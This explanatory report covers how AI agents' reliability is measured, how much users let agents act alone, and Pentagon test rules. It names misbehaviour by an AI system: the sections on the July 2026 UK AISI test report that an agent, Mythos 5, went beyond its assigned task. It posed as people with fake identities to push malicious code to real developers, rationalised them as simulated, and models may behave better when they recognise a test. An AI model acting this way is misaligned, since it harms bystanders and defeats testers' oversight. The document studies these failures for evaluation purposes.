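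The agent's surroundings vary too. *ModalSearcher* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, notes that search tools may return different results on different runs. The researchers ran three agents five times each, and the variation between runs was small compared with their own agent's lead over the other two. Separately, they had a language model mark one fixed set of answers repeatedly, which is a useful precaution because a language model used as the test oracle can also mark the same answer differently each time.

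### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Testers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. The measure pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent has a probability *p* of success on a task and its attempts are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

Researchers popularised pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, for testing programs that write code, where a computer can often run ten candidate answers and keep one that works. Pass@*k* is a poor guide to an agent that issues refunds, because a correct refund on the second attempt does not undo a wrong one on the first. In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, with *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The best agents of the time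 succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those agents are long out of date, but pass^*k* is still useful.

An average success rate does not determine pass^*k*. These three imaginary agents all succeed 90% of the time:

| Success rate on each task | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | Over 99.99% | 58% |
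| 100% on nine-tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For the agent in the first row, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For the agent in the middle row, it is (1⁸ + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. Among agents with the same average success rate, pass^8 is lowest when the rate is the same on every task and highest when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. An agent with an average of 90% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%.

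If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, a supervisor who knows which ones can do them personally and leave the rest to the agent without checking them. But if the agent fails one time in ten on every kind of task, the supervisor cannot safely leave any of them unchecked.

To estimate pass^*k*, testers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate the chance that *k* runs picked at random from those *n* all succeeded. They then average the estimates over all tasks. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 84 ways to pick three successful runs and 120 ways to pick any three, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 84/120, or 70%. Cubing the observed 90% success rate would give 73%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. Estimating pass^8 this way takes at least eight runs of every task, which is one reason many benchmarks still report single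 attempts.

### What repeated tests found in 2026

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that work out how land has changed from satellite images. Its researchers gave 12 models 226 questions three times each and published how often every model was right on all three passes, two, one or none. The percentages below follow from those counts:

| Model | Right at least once (pass@3) | Average | Right every time (pass^3) |
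|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86% | 84% | 81% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 90% | 81% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 40% | 19% |

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 89% and had a pass^3 of 85%. Its pass^3 would have been 70% if it had been equally likely to get every question right, so most of its errors fell on the same questions each time. GPT-6 Luna was much less predictable, with mixed results on 100 of the 226 questions. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. DeepSeek Flash is ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol on pass@3 but far behind it on pass^3. Among the six leading models, mixed results were about three times as common on questions that required mapping as on those the agent could answer by calculating from recorded data.

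Some benchmarks still publish only the more flattering figure. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, counts an item as correct if any of a model's three answers is right. This helps show what a model can do, but a user who asks only once will, on average, get a correct answer less often.

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems in five rounds. The consistency score falls by 0.2 each time a model changes its answer, so the typical score of 0.86 means about 0.7 changes per problem. When researchers added an irrelevant detail to the problems, accuracy fell from 55% to 44% among models that did not have to explain their answers, but consistency stayed at about 0.87, so a tester who only checked whether the answers agreed would have missed the drop in accuracy.

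These tests mostly check agents' final answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also examined the steps agents took. It found that they chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in varying order, and that the amount of computing they used varied widely. Outcomes were only modestly consistent, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy. The study dates from February, and the *EarthRecord* results suggest that the best current models are more consistent, at least on questions with a definite answer, though this may not be true of tasks that take hours.

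### How often users let agents act alone

A supervisor who sees an agent succeed ten times has to decide whether to keep checking it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people make that decision with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks before each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

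Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic attributes the difference to users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but part of the increase follows directly from the switch to automatic approval. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by saying no, so they have less reason to interrupt it. An interruption also does not always mean that the user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The people being compared also differ. The figures for automatic approval cover only users who had signed up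 since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user, and may have been more willing than most to trust the agent from the start.

It is harder to tell whether these habits track the agent's reliability. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures are consistent with calibrated trust, but also with people simply becoming less careful while the model improved.

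Other figures fit less well. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The lack of a jump also suggests that users do not adjust quickly when the agent's reliability changes. Among outside developers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where errors are presumably more likely. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

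Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. At that rate, the model would complete three such tasks in a row one time in eight, so the estimate does not justify leaving it unsupervised. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure and its own are not directly comparable.

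Users who are asked for approval give it 93% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. An overall rate like this does not show how many of the harmful requests they approve.

Anthropic built an "auto mode", in which another AI model does the approving, partly because of the high approval rate, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises the company's post. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the harmful actions. Anthropic's study does not compare how closely users check the agent with how often the agent is right on each kind of task, so it cannot show whether users' reliance is appropriate.

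### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave seven models a "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, because they wanted to measure the most the models could do. They did not specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, an instruction that had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

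The testers ran the challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

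A tester who had run Mythos 5 only once would therefore have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. When the concern is harm, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one harmful run in *k*, which at this rate would be about 90% for ten runs. That calculation is shaky because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and login details that agents in later runs found and used. The runs also differed in which of two simulated networks they used, and some had an error in their instructions.

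That error affected the most serious run. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of it:

1. The instructions wrongly put the intended route into the network off limits. Mythos 5 tried permitted approaches, which failed.
2. It found that a machine in the test contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then set out to place malicious software in a project there, expecting the machine to download it.
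3. The project it picked belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 proposed a change that contained malicious code and emailed the developers while posing as a person.
4. An outside developer examined code that the agent had uploaded and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 used a second false identity to vouch for the change.
5. The developers did not accept the change. The run ended when the agent had used up its allowance of tokens, and it was still pressing them at the time.

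The faulty instructions only partly explain the behaviour. UK AISI found that agents also went beyond their task in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of ten runs with the error, Mythos 5 tried to attack the route that the instructions had ruled out.

### How an outsider became part of the test

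Nobody had asked the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to take part. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent picked out two unconnected developers because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records. The testers learned of this only when their security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July. They stopped all the runs within an hour and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

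The maintainer was a bystander, but in a worse position than a pedestrian near a driverless taxi, who can at least see the car. The accounts appeared to belong to helpful strangers, and the maintainer had no way of knowing that a government laboratory was testing anything. Outsiders also turned out to be the test's last safeguard. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

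Other tests had reached outsiders by accident. In an assessment of four such incidents in September, Anthropic wrote that its testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a similar mistake at a company testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which then altered a real website's database.

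AISI's case was different because the testers had chosen to allow internet access, as was common practice. They had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved. They now plan to justify internet access each time, monitor tests while they run and check that each task has a permitted solution. Checking the tasks will help, but limiting what an agent can reach is more important because it works whatever the agent does.

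### Replaying the attack

The institute and Anthropic both published investigations on 23 October. Unlike most accident investigators, they could restart the agent from a chosen point in the record and see what it did next. Neither gave the agent real internet access this time.

Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays when Anthropic restarted it from early points in the run. An attack this serious had occurred in only one of the 43 original runs, so most of the variation must have come from whatever led the agent to that point, including the faulty instructions. The share of replays with an attack fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. The same kind of information made little difference once the attack was under way. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record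 showed that the developers were real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes replays that AISI started from the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code. The researchers had the model summarise its work, as in an ordinary long task, and edited the summary before letting it continue. The original summary called the real developers "personas", so the agent's mistake had become part of its notes. The researchers replaced such words, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. A simulator supplied the results of the agent's actions.

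Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 statements, counting replays in which it only made preparations. When the researchers instead asked it directly, it usually answered, after about four statements, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in their main comparison showed the same gap between answers and actions, but for three of those five the gap largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

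This is a serious problem for anyone who tests an agent by questioning it, because Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about what is permitted. Similarly, the US Army found that its aviators' reported trust in automation did not predict how they used it.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that told the agent not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which they rightly call concerning. But the instruction prevented an attack in the other 22, whereas 16 pieces of information about the maintainer had prevented none. This suggests that a plain prohibition works much better than background facts from which the agent could infer the same thing, but not well enough for an operator to rely on it alone.

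Järviniemi and colleagues also read the model's explanations. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was staged in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. Some answers cited the date being in 2026, although that was the actual year. Every faulty argument the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded completing tasks, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training to confirm it. An agent's account of its reasons can therefore be reassuring but wrong, so an interface that displays those reasons does not always help a supervisor.

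### When a model recognises a test

To find out whether the behaviour was peculiar to one run, the institute's researchers wrote 100 simulated security challenges and gave them to eight models, two to five times each:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not going further |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
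| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have attempted it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when they hit a length limit.

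Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, as people do when they know someone is watching, so its test results may not show how it acts in service.

Let *p* be the share of runs in which a model does harm when it takes the situation to be real, and *r* the share of test runs that it recognises as tests. If it never does harm in a test it recognises, the measured rate will be

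(1 − *r*) × *p*.

With *p* at 20%, a model that recognises one test in ten will show a rate of 18%, and one that recognises nine in ten will show 2%. The two models would do equal harm in service, even though the second model's test result is one-ninth of the first's.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause of the improvement. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Anthropic's replays showed a similar improvement, with newer models starting the attack in 0% to 13% of cases. However, those models were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had written, which is not how they would normally work. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published results are not enough to distinguish between them.

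Testers can't tell whether a model recognised a test just by searching its reasoning for remarks about tests. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as at least partly a test of conduct, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question may have suggested the answer, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

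A test can also exaggerate the danger if the model recognises it, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Its rate of 32% is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks were still outside its assigned task.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has identified the simulation. The July incident strongly supports this, because Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as part of an exercise and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that remarks calling the surroundings a simulation appeared in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real.

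The measures that protect outsiders may make models more likely to recognise a simulation. According to Anthropic, AISI has committed to running these tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. That is the right decision for outsiders, but a simulated internet gives a capable model more chances to notice that something is wrong. AISI's researchers are trying to make their simulations more realistic. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

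## The Pentagon's test rules and the shrinking of its test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) advises the US Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. The armed services run most operational tests, while the director's office sets test policy and oversees the larger programmes. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), Congress created the post in 1983 after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests.

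In December 2024 the office issued detailed rules for testing AI and autonomous systems. Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30.

### What the rules ask of testers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board's report, and replaced it in January 2023 with DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The test office's rules are in Manual 5000.101, which DoD (2024) published nearly two years later. Both the directive and the manual are binding. The department has also published two advisory guidebooks on developmental testing, one on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and one on autonomous systems in September 2025. The September guidebook states that it "is not a directive".

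| | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 | September 2025 guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems covered | Armed systems | AI-enabled and autonomous systems, except those using reinforcement learning or generative AI | Military systems that act physically and independently |
| Conditions | Realistic, with an enemy who adapts | Evidence and reasoning for the full range of use; test data that developers have not seen | Designed experiments, boundary searches and simulation |
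| Varying responses | Failures must be unlikely and limited in their effects | Consider that repeated training can produce different models; describe unexpected behaviour | Continuous testing and run-time assurance |
| Trust and users | Controls that trained operators understand | Users' confidence, and their ability to predict the system and react to surprises | Methods for measuring how people and machines work together |

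The directive requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but it leaves an under secretary to set the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Those thresholds largely determine how much testing a weapon needs because, by the rule of three, a limit on the failure rate that is ten times stricter requires ten times as many runs without a failure.

The directive also requires controls that show operators which actions they must take and which the system will take. That would address only part of the confusion over the Patriot's automatic mode in 2003, because the fatal order came from outside the battery.

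Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts weapons that defend a site or vehicle with people in it against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects such as missiles. The Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this description. The exemption applies only to the senior review, so these weapons must still undergo testing.

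### Where the manual is strong and weak

The manual is much more specific than the directive. Testers must define the range of conditions in which the military will use the system and explain why the evidence supports its performance across that whole range. They must also withhold some test data from the developers so that they can't tune the system to the test, though the data will still leave out any condition nobody thought of.

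The manual handles non-determinism less well. It tells testers to consider that training a model twice on the same data may produce two different models. This matters when a developer retrains a system, but a supervisor's usual problem is that one trained system responds differently to what looks like the same situation. The clause is also listed under things that testing "may include", so it is unclear whether testers have to follow it. The manual sets no minimum number of repeated runs.

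The rules on trust require testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". A crew with blind faith in a bad system would meet a literal reading of this standard. Two related requirements are more useful. Testers must assess how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected performance, and whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour.

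Testers can compare an operator's predictions with what the system does. Suppose they show an operator 40 recordings, stop each one before the system acts, and ask what it will do next. The operator is right in 27 of 30 ordinary situations but only 3 of 10 outside the system's normal limits. The overall score of 75% does not show that the operator understands the system least when it is most likely to need help.

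According to the September 2025 guidebook, the department's measures of human-machine teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Testers must therefore evaluate users' confidence without an agreed method. The experiments with trust questionnaires support the guidebook's assessment, since scores often failed to predict what people did.

### Systems that fall between the rules

The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which includes language models. Its authors planned to add both once test methods had matured. Meanwhile, an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through a targeting program called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

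A language model that suggests targets falls outside the manual because it is generative AI, and outside the September guidebook because the guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not act physically. The directive applies only if the software counts as part of a weapon. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that the department needs to update its definition accordingly.

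On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, had already ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it yearly after that. It is unclear from public reports whether the department met the 3 September deadline, or whether it has changed the manual since 2024.

In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that a quick revision would shorten testing and asked how the department would reduce the resulting risks. He warned of friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating but not replacing.

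### Assurance cases

The September guidebook recommends assurance cases as part of a test strategy. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, or good enough, for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into supporting claims. Each supporting claim needs evidence, an explanation of why the evidence is relevant, and a list of reasons it might be wrong.

An assurance case for the Patriot in 2003 might have had the main claim that batteries would very rarely fire at friendly aircraft. Its supporting claims could have included these:

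| Supporting claim | Evidence needed | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The computer rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile | Tests with realistic air traffic | Real flights may have features that the tests lack |
| Friendly aircraft identify themselves reliably | Records of replies during exercises | Equipment can fail without warning the pilot |
| Crews catch most of the computer's mistakes | Trials with false missile tracks | Training has taught crews to react quickly |
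| Crews can get help from headquarters in time | Exercises with a poor radio link | Communications equipment may be missing |

According to Hawley, the Army had never tested whether crews could correct the computer's errors. The third row would have exposed this important gap. An assurance case would have shown that the evidence was missing, but a list of completed tests would not have.

Some analysts think that testing alone cannot provide enough evidence. Butler and Finelli found that very low failure rates take impractically long to demonstrate by testing. Testers also need other evidence to show that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use, such as flight records, maps or rules that restrict where the system may operate. Physical limits and mathematical proofs can also support a claim. If a vehicle's motor cannot push it above 10 kilometres per hour, testers do not need thousands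 of runs to show that its software will not make it go faster on level ground.

Assurance cases also help after an update. If engineers change the program that classifies radar tracks, the first claim in the table needs new evidence. So does the third, because crews may now face different mistakes. The evidence about aircraft identification remains valid.

However, putting evidence into an argument does not make the evidence stronger, and a long, detailed assurance case can look more convincing than it should. Suppose the main claim depends on four supporting claims, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 81% confident that all four are true. With ten claims, that falls to about 60%.

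The person writing the case may also look mainly for evidence that supports the conclusion. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 killed 14 people. A British inquiry found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was already safe. This is a good reason to have an independent reviewer look for missing claims and weak evidence. In the Pentagon, DOT&E would do much of that work.

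### The cuts to the test office

In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the deployment of new systems. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Military Times reports that the order also ended contractor support within seven days and removed all but one of the office's senior executive posts.

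The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. A cut from 126 authorised posts to 30 is 76%. But some posts were vacant, and Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* quotes an official who said the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. A cut from 82 to 30 would be 63%.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

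| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

These figures add up to 89 posts before the cut, 37 fewer than the total of 126. Some of the difference may come from units that the reorganisation abolished. According to Military Times, one of these units handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Losing it could make it harder to write the promised test rules for generative AI.

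By January 2026 the total had recovered to 45. Cyber assessment had 9 of its original 10 posts, and space and strategic warfare had 9 of 14. Land warfare had only 5 of its 19 posts, although the Army is planning autonomous combat vehicles and supply boats.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop.

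Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff had more to do. There were about 2.1 programmes per authorised post before the cut and 3.8 after it, when there were 173 programmes and 45 posts. This is a rough measure, because the posts include administrators and some programmes need far more work than others. The officers who assess programmes told GAO that they had taken on more, including some in areas they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

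These officers have an interest in defending their office, but the staffing figures and the loss of data support their account. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", but GAO did not report a confirmed case in which the smaller office missed a fault and the weapon then failed in the field.

The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. GAO finished its audit 13 months after the order, and many weapons take longer than that to go from testing into service. An audit is also unlikely to find a problem that nobody documented. Better evidence would come from comparing the faults found after fielding in programmes with and without the office's oversight, allowing for differences in complexity.

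### Programmes outside the office's reach

Many new weapons go through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of them. The office's legal mandate does not explicitly cover these efforts. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use the faster route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

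Congress has since tried to protect the office. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Lawmakers also asked the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of a spending law's enactment, but it had not done so by May 2026. In June, GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of the faster programmes and whether the office needs its own store of test data, though it made no formal recommendations.

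### Permission to waive test requirements

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by law. The strategy also called for the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release.

The board cannot cancel operational tests that Congress has required. But most of the detailed rules for autonomous systems, including those on whether users can predict a system's behaviour, come from department documents, so the board could waive many of them without changing the manual. It is not publicly clear which test requirements, if any, the board has waived.

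War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon no longer has enough capacity to evaluate generative AI independently and relies instead on benchmarks from the companies that sell it. In 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It may have improved greatly since then, but no later figures are public, so outsiders cannot check.

The Responsible AI Division, which is responsible for the Pentagon's AI principles, is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes a second GAO report, published on 14 October. In February, the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan remained incomplete. The division belongs to the Pentagon's chief AI office, so these vacancies are separate from the cuts to DOT&E.

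GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this is. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when officials might not yet have made a monitoring plan.

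### The missing public reports

By 31 July 2026, the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in August to restore them. Terrill (2026) reported their request at the end of that month in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

The law that Warren and Norcross cite in their letter requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of a restricted annual report, but the quoted passage does not require the office to put it on a public website. They argue that Congress always intended the public to have access.

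Publishing test reports is useful whether or not the law requires it. The office's 2005 report on the Patriot recommended simulations with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft. Because the report was public, outsiders could check whether later tests followed that advice. Published reports can also help engineers on other programmes avoid mistakes that testers have already found.

### The case for moving faster

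In a speech in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was willing to accept more mistakes in buying weapons if troops were less likely to fight without equipment they needed. In January he argued similarly that moving too slowly on AI was a greater danger to the United States than imperfect alignment.

The argument is strongest when troops already face a threat. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes Hegseth's September 2026 instructions on counter-drone weapons. Commanders must consider both the danger of delay and the danger of using the weapon. They should also accept relevant test results from other parts of the military, and officials may give temporary approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. The memorandum retains testing but stops one service from repeating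 tests that another has already done. Reused results still have to apply to the new location, as the differences between Waymo's cities show.

A simple calculation can help decide when a test is worth the delay. Let *c* be the number of lives lost while troops wait for the system, *s* the chance that it has a serious fault, and *d* the chance that the test finds that fault. If *h* is the number of people the fault would kill before users discovered and corrected it, testing saves more lives than it costs when

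*s* × *d* × *h* > *c*.

If a counter-drone weapon would save two lives a month, delaying it for a three-month test would lose six lives. If there is a 20% chance that the weapon has a serious fault and an 80% chance that the test would find it, the test is worthwhile only if the fault would kill more than 37 people. Fielding the weapon immediately would probably be right. But if the weapon would save only one life a year, the same delay would lose a quarter of a life on average, and the test would be worthwhile for a fault that would kill two people.

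Monitoring a weapon after it enters service also matters in this calculation, because finding faults quickly makes *h* smaller and strengthens the case for early use. If the military cuts both testing before fielding and monitoring afterwards, it loses that advantage.

The F-16's ground collision system is an example of how delay can lead to lost aircraft. Flight testing ended in 2010, but the Air Force did not introduce the system until September 2014. It has since saved about one aircraft a year, so introducing it four years earlier might have saved about four more. Flight testing did not cause that four-year gap, however, because it had already finished.

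GAO has also criticised the Pentagon's test system for being slow to help developers. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* summarises GAO's December 2025 report, which found that policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not provide for early involvement of testers, repeated testing during development or regular feedback from users. This supports Hegseth's claim that the system needed reform. But GAO recommended involving testers earlier, which is difficult with fewer testers. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, and according to Warren's office it had addressed none by August 2026.

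Testing can be sped up without giving up independent checks. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington research institute, recommended shared simulation tools and earlier work with operators. It also proposed safety rules for test ranges that reflect the lower risk to life when a vehicle has no crew. The Defense Science Board had found in 2012 that range safety rules often stopped autonomous vehicles from making the decisions that testers needed to see.

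### Combat as a test

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's work on drones and robots. A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team plans to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October.

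West and Strasiser want the military to buy systems based on how they perform in use. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", they wrote in October, according to MeriTalk. They said they would not declare systems ready on paper, because commanders had to be able to use them in combat.

Their approach addresses several of the difficulties testers face. In combat, the users and the enemy are real, and conditions arise that nobody thought to list. Exercises can include commanders and neighbouring units as well as operators. Experience with the F-16 supports this argument, because squadron pilots found a kind of nuisance activation that the test flights had apparently missed.

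Critics respond that discovering problems this way harms users and the people around them. Three aircrew died in 2003 because of Patriot weaknesses that earlier tests had partly revealed.

Combat records are also incomplete. Suppose a unit sends out 100 attack drones, records 70 hits and 10 misses, and loses contact with the other 20. If analysts count only the recorded outcomes, the success rate is 88%. The true rate could be from 70% to 90%, and is probably towards the lower end if drones that crash early are less likely to send back video. Recorded hits don't show whether the drone chose the right target. Someone has to investigate that separately, often in territory the enemy controls.

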